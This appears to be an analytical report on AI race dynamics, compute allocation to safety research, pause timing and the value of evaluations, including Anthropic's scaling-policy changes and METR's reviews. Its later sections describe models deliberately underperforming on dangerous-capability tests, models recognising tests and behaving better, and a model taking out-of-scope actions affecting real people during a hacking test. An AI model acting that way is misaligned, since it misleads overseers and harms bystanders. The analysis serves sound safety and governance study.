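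A developer can also expand safety research without a pause by taking compute from either customers or capability research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* compares the two options by how much danger each removes per unit of service that customers lose. The better option depends on how well the chips used for capability research can serve customers once the takeoff period ends. If customers can use them immediately, slowing capability research deprives customers of a lot of service by delaying that moment, so they lose less if the developer takes compute from them now. If the chips are poorly suited to serving customers, they lose little from a delay, and capability research should give up some of its compute. In the main calibration, the better option changes when customers can use 63.5 percent of all compute after the takeoff period, compared with 45 percent at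 full speed before it ends.

If capability research already uses more than about 64 percent of compute, taking some of it causes little delay, and capability research becomes the better place to take compute from, whatever happens to the chips later. Anthropic may be in that position, since at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers, though capability research alone could still be below 64 percent. On these accounts, Anthropic should probably slow its capability work before it rations customers' compute further.

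Most of the extra safety compute should come early, whoever provides it. Knowledge gained early protects people from more of the later models, and customers lose less by giving up compute while chips are scarcer and models are weaker. In the best plan that takes compute only from customers, safety research starts with more than a third of all compute and falls back to 5 percent by the middle of the capability scale.

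### When a later pause is better

Gan's equations show why waiting until month 9.2 to pause makes sense only if safety research triples in productivity and half of all safety knowledge becomes useless along the way. By that month, the developer has covered only 18 percent of the capability scale. A month of research then produces 22 percent more knowledge than at the start, and 14 percent more of it survives to any later model, so the month is about 39 percent more useful. But the developer has already faced 6 percent of the full-speed hazard without the extra protection, and the model it holds during the pause is about four times as dangerous as the first one. These gains and losses nearly cancel, so waiting lowers the chance of catastrophe by only 3 percentage points. In a 36-month takeoff, the best time to pause is month 26.1, and waiting until then lowers the chance by 6 points.

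A cap on the monthly hazard can require the pause to start even later. Under the same two conditions and a looser cap of 0.15 a month, a 12-month pause meets both requirements only if it begins between months 13.5 and 15.8. If it begins earlier, too much of the knowledge fades before the final models arrive, and if it begins later, the hazard exceeds the cap before the pause starts. At the original cap of 0.0492, no starting date works.

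Bostrom expects research to speed up much more abruptly. He supposes that once researchers have the finished system, they make very rapid progress for a few weeks or months and fairly fast progress for about another year, then slow down because they have solved the easier problems. A short pause that begins when the system is finished would therefore capture most of the benefit. In Gan's model, the last month of a pause produces as much knowledge as the first. If Bostrom is right about how quickly researchers run out of easy problems, a long pause is worth less than Gan's formula implies, whenever it begins.

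### Ten versions of safety research

Because nobody knows how effective safety research will be, Gan tests six rules in ten versions of his scenario. The versions differ in the safety yield, how it grows, how much knowledge survives, whether safety research benefits from growing compute or also advances capability, and whether danger continues after the takeoff period. Full speed carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe in every version. Each rule uses 12 months of delay, except the one that only sets a minimum share for safety research, which causes no delay.

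| Rule (change in the chance of catastrophe, in percentage points) | Main scenario | Worst version | Best version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares for customers and safety research | −58.6 | −15.3 | −70.9 |
| Pause, with freed compute in safety research | −54.8 | −20.8 | −67.8 |
| Minimum share for safety research alone | −29.1 | −7.4 | −43.7 |
| Pause, with all compute for customers | −12.3 | −6.4 | −16.7 |
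| Cap on the monthly hazard | −10.5 | +24.5 | −73.7 |
| Lag on research models | −6.8 | +12.1 | −36.0 |

The pauses do worse here than in the earlier comparison because the developer catches up afterwards.

In the main scenario, two rules require at least 25 percent of compute to go to safety research. The one that also slows capability research reduces risk twice as much as the other, but the slowdown would do harm if safety research produced no new knowledge.

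The four rules that do not rely on late delay lower the risk in all ten versions. The cap raises it in four versions and the lag in three, including those in which the safety yield is half or a quarter of Gan's figure. Both rules slow development mainly near the end, when delay is most dangerous. They do best when safety research benefits from the growth in compute, because research then produces the most knowledge in the late months.

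## Does better safety research calm a race or speed it up?

Safety research makes any given AI model less dangerous, but developers may respond to the lower risk by going faster, which offsets part of the gain. The size and even the direction of this offset vary between models of AI races. In Gan's model of three companies, it removes roughly a quarter to a third of the gain. In a simple extension of the Armstrong model, it can exceed the whole gain, so that better research makes disaster more likely. Fudenberg and Koh find instead that faster progress on safety makes it easier for firms to hold back.

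### When a racing company stops speeding up

Each company in Gan's model picks one share of compute for capability research and keeps it throughout the takeoff period. Suppose a company is deciding whether to raise that share enough to arrive one month sooner.

Arriving sooner increases the danger. The value of a month, *V*, now refers to delay from slower research throughout the takeoff period, rather than from a pause. If all *N* companies arrived a month sooner, the cumulative hazard would rise by *V*. If only one did, it would rise by *V*/*N*, because each company's models contribute an equal share of the danger.

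Against this, the company gets its payoff a month earlier, which is worth *r* = 0.25 percent to a company that discounts the future at 3 percent a year. It is also more likely to win the commercial prize, because each month of head start multiplies its odds against each rival by e<sup>κ</sup>. Gan sets κ at 0.075, so a month's lead raises the chance of winning from 33.3 to 35 percent. He also assumes that every company keeps a stake worth 1 if there is no catastrophe, and that the winner gets a further 3. The company's expected payoff then rises from 2 to about 2.05, or by 2.5 percent. This gain is κ × π × (*N* − 1)/*N*, where π is the prize's share of everything the companies have at stake (here one half).

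The company keeps speeding up until the cost of another month equals the gain:

*V*/*N* = *r* + κ × π × (*N* − 1)/*N*

Multiplying both sides by *N* gives the stopping condition:

*V* = *N* × *r* + κ × (*N* − 1) × π

With three companies, the threshold is 3 × 0.0025 + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, or about 0.083. A racing company refuses any delay that would reduce cumulative hazard by less than 0.083 a month. The contest for the prize accounts for 0.075 of this.

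Nobody has measured κ. Gan chose it so that the condition holds when companies put 50 percent of their compute into capability research, which is the speed he assumes for the race. The condition describes a stable outcome only if *V* rises as companies speed up, which it does in the main calibration because a faster race reaches the dangerous levels with less safety knowledge. If the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, no value of κ makes 50 percent an equilibrium.

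### Better research in Gan's race

If every company had to raise its share of compute for safety research from 5 to 25 percent, safety knowledge would build up 1.6 times as fast. If capability research then stayed at 50 percent of compute, the chance of catastrophe under Gan's equations would fall from 75 to 46 percent.

Companies raise capability research from 50 to 75 percent of compute, because delay has become less valuable. A month of delay now brings more learning, but there is much less danger left for that learning to remove, because the cumulative hazard at the old speed has fallen from 1.39 to 0.61. The value of a month's delay drops from 8.3 to about 6.3 percent, while the gain from arriving early has not changed. With companies moving faster, the chance of catastrophe falls only to 53.6 percent. The extra research could have removed 29 percentage points at the old speed, but the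 faster race puts back almost 8 of them, or about a quarter.

When a company spends 75 percent of its compute on capability research and 25 percent on safety, it has none left for customers. The companies would go even faster if they had more compute to move, so this limit makes the offset smaller. But they reach the limit only because their payoffs don't include revenue from customers. A real company would probably protect its revenue, which could also make the offset smaller. Under the same assumption, a company in this model would take compute from customers to raise its own safety share if Gan let it choose that share. The model can therefore predict how companies respond to more safety research, but it can't explain why they do so little of it.

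A smaller increase gives a similar result. With 10 percent of compute for safety, capability research rises to 59 percent and the chance of catastrophe falls to 67.5 percent, where unchanged speed would have given 65. Nor does the offset depend much on the starting risk. If full speed carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, and κ again fits a race at 50 percent, the companies choose the same research shares as before. The 25 percent safety share then lowers the chance to about 15 percent instead of 12, and the offset is about a fifth. (Below a starting risk of roughly 12 percent, no κ fits, because companies would go faster than Gan assumes even without a prize.)

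Gan also varies how much knowledge the usual research effort produces, without changing its share of compute.

| Safety yield, relative to the main scenario | Chance of catastrophe if capability research stays at 50% | Capability research when companies race | Chance of catastrophe when companies race | Part of the gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 86% | 95% | 89% | – |
| 1 | 75% | 50% | 75% | – |
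| 1.25 | 63% | 61% | 66% | 26% |
| 1.5 | 51% | 78% | 59% | 34% |
| 2 | 32% | 95% | 44% | 29% |

As the first row shows, companies also race harder when safety research is worse than in the main scenario, because they learn so little by waiting that it is hardly worthwhile. Improving the yield from 0.75 to 1 therefore slows the race. Capability research falls from 95 to 50 percent of compute, and the chance of catastrophe drops by 14 points, more than the 11 that better research would have removed at an unchanged speed. Better research makes delay more valuable while there is still plenty of danger to remove, but less valuable once much of it is gone. In this calibration, the main scenario is close to the point where this effect reverses. If safety research is much weaker than Gan assumes, the first improvements should slow the race.

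### How shared research can backfire

In the Armstrong model, the only way to make AI safer is to take precautions, which lower a team's score. The following extension, which is a new calculation and not a result from the literature, adds another. Suppose that published research prevents a fraction *z* of the disasters that missing precautions would otherwise cause, whoever wins. A winner whose safety level is *s* then avoids disaster with probability

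*z* + (1 − *z*)*s*

As before, *D* is the lead, *e* is the enmity, and the second team can overtake only with a safety level just below *s* − *D*. Overtaking pays if

*z* + (1 − *z*)(*s* − *D*) > (1 − *e*) × [*z* + (1 − *z*)*s*]

which simplifies to

*e* × [*z* + (1 − *z*)*s*] > (1 − *z*)*D*

The left side is what the second team gains by winning instead of losing. The right side is the extra risk of disaster it accepts by dropping enough precautions to win. For a given *s*, shared research raises the gain, because there is more likely to be a prize, and lowers the extra risk, because dropping precautions does less harm. Both changes give the second team more reason to overtake.

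To remove the temptation, the leader has to cut its own precautions until the two sides are equal. Its chance of avoiding disaster is then

(1 − *z*) × *D*/*e*

and this falls as research improves. With *D* = 0.3 and *e* = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 0.4 + 0.6*z*. If research prevents a fifth of disasters, the leader's safety level drops from 0.6 to 0.35, and the risk rises from 40 to 52 percent. Both teams lose by it. The leader's expected payoff falls from 0.60 to 0.48 and the second team's from 0.30 to 0.24, so both would prefer that nobody had published the research.

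This stops when the leader's safety level falls to 0.3. At that level the leader stays ahead even if the second team takes no precautions, so it never needs to go lower. The leader reaches this level when *z*/(1 − *z*) = *D*/*e* − *D* = 0.3, which means *z* = 0.23. Beyond that point the risk is 0.7 × (1 − *z*), so every further improvement lowers it.

| Disasters that research prevents (*z*) | Leader's safety level | Risk if precautions did not change | Risk in the safest equilibrium | Risk in the most dangerous equilibrium |
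|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 40% | 40% | 70% |
| 0.1 | 0.49 | 36% | 46% | 63% |
| 0.2 | 0.35 | 32% | 52% | 56% |
| 0.23 | 0.30 | 31% | 54% | 54% |
| 0.43 | 0.30 | 23% | 40% | 40% |
| 0.6 | 0.30 | 16% | 28% | 28% |

The safety levels are those of the safest equilibrium. That equilibrium is safer than it was without research only if research prevents more than 43 percent of disasters. The last column shows the case where the second team has already dropped all its precautions. The leader is then at the floor from the start, and research lowers the risk at every step. Research can therefore backfire when the teams had coordinated on the safe outcome. With enmity of 1 it never backfires, because the leader is already at the floor.

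The result holds even if teams do not know each other's capabilities. When nobody knows any team's capability, Armstrong and colleagues find that each team chooses a safety level of µ/(*en*), where *n* is the number of teams and µ is the highest possible capability. Adding shared research to that version multiplies the chance of avoiding disaster by 1 − *z*, as above. The leader has no floor at *D* in this version, so the risk can rise further. For two teams with µ = 0.6 and *e* = 0.5, the risk climbs from 40 percent to a peak of 62.5 percent as research improves, and falls below 40 percent only when research prevents more than three fifths of disasters.

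### Cheaper precautions and private methods

In the same model, research has the opposite effect if it lets teams take the same precautions with less loss of speed. Suppose full safety lowers a team's score by 0.8 instead of 1. The second team is still 0.3 behind, but it gains less from each precaution it skips, so it has to give up 0.3 ÷ 0.8 = 0.375 of its safety to overtake. The leader can therefore raise its own safety level to 0.375 ÷ 0.5 = 0.75, and the risk falls from 40 to 25 percent. If full safety lowers the score by only 0.6, the risk falls to zero.

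Who can use a method also matters. The next table is again for research that prevents a fifth of disasters, with the same lead and enmity as before.

| Who can use the method | Leader's safety level | Risk in the safest equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.60 | 40% |
| Both teams | 0.35 | 52% |
| Only the leader | 0.67 | 27% |
| Only the second team | 0.30 | 70% |

When only the leader has the method, the second team is better off letting the leader win, since the leader's AI is much safer than anything the second team could build in time. When only the second team has it, overtaking becomes so attractive that the leader has to fall back to the floor. These figures are a weak argument for secrecy, because in this model only the winner finishes. If the losing team also deployed its AI, withholding the method from that team would expose everyone to an AI built without it.

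Some teams may also refuse a method that would not lower their score. *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom)* argues informally that financial incentives may lead reckless labs to reject even convincing safety research, while cautious labs are protected from the same pressure by their leaders' values. If the cautious lab is ahead and using the method does not lower its score, the table suggests that this difference between the labs makes the race safer. But if the method lowers the leader's score by 0.1, the lead shrinks to 0.2 and the risk returns to 40 percent. Any larger reduction makes the race more dangerous than it was without the method.

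### Other models in which safety gains invite risk

Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe studied this problem in a 2022 working paper. Modeling Cooperation, which built an interactive version of their model, presents the problem as a hypothetical puzzle in *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*. Researchers discover how to align many AI systems with little loss of performance and tell every company how to do it, yet a few years later the systems that companies deploy are as risky as before. This happens because companies face a trade-off between safety and performance. The discovery lets them build the same system more safely, but it also lets them build a stronger system at the old level of risk, and competition pushes them towards the stronger one.

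Companies stop offsetting safety improvements once they cannot easily improve performance any further, a point Modeling Cooperation calls the performance boundary. Companies that care little about safety are already there, so any improvement in safety reduces risk. Companies that care somewhat about safety can still become more reckless, so only large improvements are certain to help. The Armstrong extension has the same pattern, with the leader's floor in place of the performance boundary.

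Modeling Cooperation is more doubtful that the offset could exceed the whole gain from safety research. In the Trager model, this happens only if the improvement works at every level of performance and a particular formula decides who wins, and the group considers it highly unlikely in practice. The same doubt applies to the Armstrong extension, which assumes that research prevents the same fraction of disasters however careless the winner was, and that the slightest advantage in score decides the race. If research helped careful teams more than careless ones, or if a higher score didn't guarantee a win, the second team would be less tempted to sacrifice safety to overtake the first.

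Stafford and colleagues nevertheless find that safety research can backfire, using quite different assumptions. In their model, two states can wait for more knowledge or deploy a stronger or weaker version of a risky technology. In one example, enmity is 0.3 and one state is a step ahead of the other. If the most powerful version has more than about a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster, there is an equilibrium in which both states wait, and use the weaker version if the laggard catches up. If the chance is below about 17 percent, both states deploy their most powerful version immediately.

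If research cuts that chance from 21 to 16 percent, the probability of the race ending in disaster rises from about 4 to about 17 percent, given the other numbers in the example. Even if research cut the chance to 6 percent, the race would end in disaster about 6 percent of the time, still more often than when the technology was too dangerous to use. At higher enmity, states accept greater dangers to begin with, so improvements are more likely to help. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes withhold small safety advances until they add up to a large one. That advice fits weapons that states have so far been too cautious to deploy better than it fits commercial AI, since companies already deploy their strongest models or use them internally.

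### When faster safety progress favours restraint

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the safety threshold rises at a fixed speed, *g*, below the firms' full speed of 1. A firm's profit at any moment is e<sup>α*A* − β*B*</sup>, so it rises with the firm's own capability, *A*, and falls with its rival's, *B*. Since α is larger than β, both firms' profits grow if they advance together. In the simplest version, the hazard is a constant, λ, when the capability frontier is above the threshold and zero otherwise.

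Suppose both firms are level and exactly on the threshold. If they pace, they advance together at speed *g* without danger, and their profits grow at *g*(α − β). If they race, their profits grow at α − β, but disaster may end them at any time. Racing adds (1 − *g*)(α − β) to growth, while the risk of disaster subtracts λ. If λ is smaller than the added growth, each firm does better by racing whatever its rival does, so pacing cannot last.

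The second cutoff comes from the firm that is ahead. The danger depends only on the leader's capability, so a leader that slows to speed *g* on the threshold makes both firms safe until its rival catches up. In the meantime, it gives up (1 − *g*)α of growth. If λ is larger than this loss, slowing down is worthwhile even for a leader that expects its rival to race forever, so both firms always racing at full speed is no longer an equilibrium.

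Between the two cutoffs, either outcome is possible. Both firms would prefer to pace, but neither can bring that about alone. If one of two level firms slows down while the other races, the racing firm carries the frontier above the threshold anyway, and the careful firm faces the same danger with lower profits. The main theorem consists of these three regions. (For hazards that are not constant, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with the constant hazard that would make a race from the threshold equally valuable.)

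The next table sets α = 2 and β = 1 and adds, as an example, what happens at a hazard of 0.3.

| Speed of the safety threshold (*g*) | Lower cutoff | Upper cutoff | Equilibria at a hazard of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Racing |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Pacing |

With faster safety progress, a race goes from certain in the first row to avoidable in the second, and in the third firms do not race. Racing is equally dangerous in all three rows, but a firm that keeps to the safe pace gives up half of its possible speed in the first row and only a tenth in the last. Firms that keep to the safe pace in the last row therefore go almost twice as fast as they would if they kept to it in the first.

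### Why racing can survive fast safety progress

If the hazard is constant, both cutoffs shrink towards zero as *g* approaches 1, so fast enough safety progress always rules out a permanent race. But the middle region never quite disappears, and if the hazard lies in it, the firms may still race simply because each expects the other to.

The problem is harder to solve if the hazard starts at zero on the threshold and grows with the distance above it, which seems more realistic. When safety advances almost as fast as the firms can, a racing firm gains little over a pacing one, but it also rises above the threshold very slowly and so faces little danger for a long time. The reward for racing and the danger of racing shrink together. In an example with α = 2, β = 1 and a discount rate of 3, racing is an equilibrium at *g* = 0.5 if the hazard rises by less than about 7.5 for each unit of distance.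 As *g* approaches 1, that limit falls to 4. If the hazard rises by less than 4 per unit, permanent racing remains an equilibrium however fast safety advances.

Fudenberg and Koh prove that, for the hazards they consider, faster safety progress never makes racing easier to sustain or pacing harder. They describe two effects. Faster progress reduces the danger racing firms face, which favours racing, and it reduces what pacing firms give up, which favours pacing. If the hazard does not rise more and more steeply with distance, the second effect is at least as strong as the first. The first effect produces the offset in Gan's model.

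The theorem applies to firms near the threshold. A leader far above it would have to wait a long time for safety to catch up, while its existing models remained dangerous, and it may do better to keep racing. People who think alignment research is already far behind the frontier can therefore accept the theorem and still expect a race.

### What the research changes

The predictions differ because safety research has a different effect in each model. In Gan's model, it makes every capability level less dangerous by the same proportion, but no level becomes completely safe. A company can always gain on its rivals by accepting a little more danger, and it gains more speed by doing so when there is less danger. In the Armstrong extension, research protects careless teams more than careful ones, so it weakens the penalty for undercutting a rival. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, it raises the level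 that firms can reach in complete safety, so firms that keep to the safe pace can grow more.

Real research projects can have any of these effects. A filter that stops a dangerous model from causing harm, even if its developer skipped most of the testing, resembles the shared research in the Armstrong extension. Research that reduces the resources needed for testing makes skipping the tests less profitable. For example, OpenAI's monitoring of its riskiest work adds about 20 percent to that work's compute use. If research cut that to 5 percent, a rival would gain much less by going without monitoring. An alignment method that reliably works up to some known level of capability comes closest to raising a threshold. It helps only if developers can tell where the threshold is, and Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms always know.

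One project may also have several of these effects at once. A method that makes all models safer and lets developers skip a slow round of testing would make speed less dangerous, which encourages a race, and make precautions less time-consuming, which discourages it. Neither Gan's model nor the Armstrong extension includes both effects.

There is little evidence on how strongly developers would respond to better safety research. Modeling Cooperation says that with everyday technologies such as seatbelts and bicycle helmets, people who feel safer usually take more risks, which cancels some of the benefit but not all of it. In the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, players took noticeably more chances only when the risk was low. If companies behaved the same way, they would cancel almost none of the benefit of research that reduced a very high risk to a high one, and they would cancel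 more as AI became safer. But those players also tended to copy their rivals, so even a small change in one company's behaviour could spread to the others.

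## What does evaluation add if it neither slows nor protects?

Evaluation provides information, which helps only if a bad result would change what the developer does. Sometimes it does. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training after their models misbehaved.

### What a test is worth

Suppose one new model in five is dangerous, and a test catches 80 percent of dangerous models but wrongly flags 10 percent of safe ones. Out of 100 models, it flags 16 of the 20 dangerous ones and 8 of the 80 safe ones.

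| What the developer does | Models held back | Dangerous models released |
|---|---|---|
| Releases everything | 0 | 20 |
| Tests, but ignores flags | 0 | 20 |
| Tests, and holds flagged models | 24 | 4 |
| Holds everything | 100 | 0 |

Holding back flagged models cuts the chance of releasing a dangerous model from 20 to 4 percent, but a third of the flagged models are safe. A model that passes still has about a 5 percent chance of being dangerous (4 out of 76).

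Suppose the developer loses 100 units when it releases a dangerous model and 30 in revenue and position when it holds any model back. Without the test, its best choice is to release everything, which loses it 20 per model on average. If it holds back the models the test flags, it loses 0.04 × 100 + 0.24 × 30 = 11.2. The test is therefore worth 8.8 per model.

A flagged model has a two-thirds chance of being dangerous, so if the loss from holding a model were more than 67, the developer would release even flagged models. If the loss were less than about 5, it would hold even models that passed. In both cases the test is worthless, even though it is more accurate than guessing, because its result never changes the decision.

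### A rival with a comparable model

Holding back is less useful when a rival has a model just as capable and dangerous. Suppose a release by either company does the full 100 units of damage to both, and a second release adds no further damage.

| Chance that the rival releases anyway | What the developer does with flagged models | Chance that a dangerous model gets out | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
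| 0% | Holds them | 4% | 8.8 |
| 25% | Holds them | 8% | 4.8 |
| 50% | Holds them | 12% | 0.8 |
| Above 55% | Releases them | 20% | 0 |

The test is equally accurate in every row. Once the rival's chance of releasing exceeds 55 percent, holding a flagged model prevents less expected damage than the 30 units the developer loses by holding it, so the developer stops holding flagged models. The public might still want it to hold them. If the rival had a 75 percent chance of releasing, holding flagged models would lower the public's risk from 20 to 16 percent, and the public does not bear the developer's 30-unit loss.

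These results depend on how the dangers from different companies combine. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends only on the capability frontier, so a company doesn't reduce it by holding back an AI model that its rival has already matched. In Gan's model of three companies, each company's AI models add their own share of the hazard, and a company that holds back removes its share whatever the others do. The first assumption fits an AI model that gives away a dangerous recipe, since one release is enough to make the recipe available. The second fits an AI model that might escape its developer's control, because each company running one adds another chance of escape.

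The rival may also test its model. If it uses an equally accurate test and holds flagged models too, a dangerous model gets out whenever either test misses it. That happens in 36 percent of dangerous cases, or 7.2 percent of all cases. If both companies instead agree to hold whenever either test raises a flag, both tests have to miss, and the risk falls to 0.8 percent. The companies then hold back 34 percent of models instead of 24. (This assumes that the two tests make independent mistakes. Companies that use similar tests will tend to miss the same models.)

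Even without an agreement, each company does better by holding flagged models if it expects the other to do the same, because holding then prevents 53 units of expected damage and loses the company 30. If it expects the other to ignore flags, holding prevents no damage. There are again two equilibria, as in Carlsmith's example of two countries that each decide whether to rush.

### Promises that depend on what rivals do

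Anthropic's promises about acting on its evaluations have moved from the first row of that table towards the others. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that the company's original 2023 policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The commitment did not depend on what rivals did, and Anthropic dropped it in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports an executive's explanation that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

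The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July 2026 commits the company to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. These are models that could replace the company's entire research staff at a competitive cost or that have roughly doubled the pace of AI progress.

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
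- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

In the example, these are the cases where the rival is unlikely to release and where the rival also acts on its flags. The policy contains no promise to delay when a close rival has weak safeguards. In that case, delaying benefits the developer least, but the public is also in the most danger. Anthropic adds that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

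If Anthropic goes ahead despite a high industry-wide risk, partly because other companies' models would be dangerous anyway, it must also compare its capabilities and precautions with those of its rivals, explain the benefits of continuing and describe what it has done to warn the public. If that reasoning plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report. These conditions make it harder to use a rival as an excuse, but they do not require a delay.

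Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that if careful developers pause alone, those with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose the ability to do safety research. The example supports this only when a rival is likely to release a comparable model. If the chance of that is 25 percent, holding back is still worthwhile. But both promises to delay require clear or strong evidence about competitors, and Anthropic expects it will often lack the information to tell whether they apply. Two careful companies that knew little about each other could therefore both go ahead.

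The AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin has criticised Anthropic for giving up its unilateral commitments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility is useful because, with a fixed promise to hold back, Anthropic would sometimes lose its position without preventing any harm. But it also gives rivals less reason to expect that Anthropic will hold back, and in the example, whether they hold back themselves can depend on that expectation.

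### How long danger can go unnoticed

The example has one test with a known accuracy, but real evaluators have many tests, which cover some dangers better than others. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models this by ranking dangers from 0 to 10. Each test checks for a particular level, and the evaluators' estimate is the highest level that any test has detected. The model has no false alarms, so the estimate can be too low but never too high.

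A detection rate, *r*, measures how well the tests cover each part of the scale. If *r* is constant, the chance that every test misses a model whose danger is *d* units above a threshold is

e^(−*r* × *d*)

Bova and his co-authors set the threshold at 5 and let danger rise by one unit per period. They compare strong tests with tests a quarter as likely to detect danger, first with equal coverage at every level and then with very little coverage above level 6. The next table gives the rates that match their results.

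| Detection rate up to level 6 | Detection rate above level 6 | Chance of never noticing that AI has crossed the threshold | Average delay if they do notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | Almost none | 0.5 periods |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 8% | 1.5 periods |
| 2 | 0.1 | 9% | Just under 0.5 periods |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 41% | 1.3 periods |

Weak tests work fairly well if evaluators keep using them at every level, because each new level gives evaluators another chance to notice that the threshold has been crossed. They work badly if coverage stops soon after the threshold. The average delay in the last row is shorter than with consistent weak testing only because it excludes the 41 percent of cases in which nobody ever notices the crossing. If the threshold lies well beyond the point where coverage drops off, evaluators have a more than 80 percent chance of missing the crossing, even if their tests are strong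 at lower levels.

Evaluators who test only for the most severe dangers have little warning that models are approaching the threshold, and they may cut their budget because nothing seems to be happening. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing a fixed budget between dangers just ahead of current models and more severe ones. They also warn that evaluators who start late have to spend more in less time to reach the same detection rate.

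Drawing on race models such as Armstrong's, Bova and his co-authors assume that competition leads companies to spend less on new tests as AI becomes more capable and the rewards for speed grow. At first, the tests that companies have already paid for stay ahead of their models, and estimates of danger become more accurate. Then the models overtake the tests, and the estimates fall far behind just after the threshold. Regulators would have seen a long run of good measurements right before the failure. The simulation shows the consequences of cutting spending on tests in this way, but not how much real companies would cut.

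Slower development and evaluation can help each other in this model. Slower development gives evaluators more time to build tests for the next levels, although with a fixed set of tests it doesn't change how far past the threshold an AI model is when someone notices. Test results can also help people decide when to slow down. Gan cites a 2026 result by Koh and Sanguanmoo that a speed limit that adapts to new information gives the best worst-case guarantee when society is still learning about a technology's dangers.

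According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's best task-based tests of whether AI can automate AI research have saturated. Models do so well on these tests that the scores no longer show how capable the models are. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less conviction than before.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low. But METR, an independent evaluation group, thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. It published this view on 5 November, 16 weeks after that date. In Gan's full-speed takeoff, capability covers more than half of its range in the last 16 weeks, so a similar delay would leave little time to act on the warning.

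### Models that recognise a test

A capable model may notice that someone is testing it and behave better than it otherwise would. Bova and his co-authors cite a 2024 study by Apollo Research, another evaluation group, in which some models deliberately did worse on tests of dangerous capabilities. By 2026, whenever a model's behaviour appeared to improve, developers had to consider whether it had noticed the test.

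One dispute began when the UK's AI Security Institute tested AI models' hacking skills. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that its model Mythos 5 took actions outside the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from awareness of the test. Either could produce good behaviour in a test, so more tests of the same kind wouldn't show which explanation is correct.

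In the earlier example, suppose that half of the dangerous models the test would have caught now detect the test and behave well during it. The test then catches 40 percent of dangerous models instead of 80. If the developer still holds back only flagged models, it releases a dangerous one 12 percent of the time instead of 4, and a model that passes has a 14 percent chance of being dangerous.

A developer that doesn't know this can end up worse off than if it had never tested. Suppose it loses only 10 for each model it holds. Without a test, it would hold every model and lose 10 on each. If it believes the test still catches 80 percent, it releases the models that pass and expects to lose 6.4 per model, but it actually loses 0.12 × 100 + 0.16 × 10 = 13.6.

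Evaluators can check a test's accuracy by training hidden flaws into models and counting how many the test finds. Anthropic's scaling policy similarly commits the company to testing its auditing methods with simulated attacks. The results are only a rough guide, because planted flaws may be easier to find than accidental ones.

### What METR could not rule out

The possibility that a test misses danger in an unsafe model also matters in METR's review of Anthropic's argument about misalignment, the risk that its models pursue harmful goals of their own. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from very low to low. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases the rating on several claims, including that its models probably lack strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment is unlikely, and that the company would probably prevent most of the harm if it occurred. One limitation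 it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say METR's best guess is that the risk was indeed low. Their main reason is that the models' capabilities were limited, rather than that Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training worked. They call Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and are not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

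This agreement is less reassuring than it appears, because limited capabilities protect people only until a more capable model arrives, and the review gives little reason to expect that the same methods would reveal the danger then. Such an assessment can support releasing today's model, but a regulator could not use it to approve the next one.

In May, METR (2026) had similarly found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from automated research. Better access may help with some of these problems. For the misalignment review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could veto publication, although it removed nothing. The Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) describes newer terms that Anthropic announced in October. Six METR staff now have almost the same access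 to internal tools and systems as the company's risk team, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. Access lets evaluators see evidence that the company might have overlooked or withheld, but it doesn't by itself give them a test that a clever model can't recognise.

### Measuring how well safety research works

Evaluation can also help estimate the safety yield. A regulator's ability to promise both a hazard cap and a limit on delay depends on this yield, which, as Gan stresses, nobody has measured in units of hazard. An estimate could change which rule the regulator chooses even if it didn't affect the release of any particular model. If the yield were low, for example, the regulator could set fixed shares of compute instead of promising a cap that would take years to meet.

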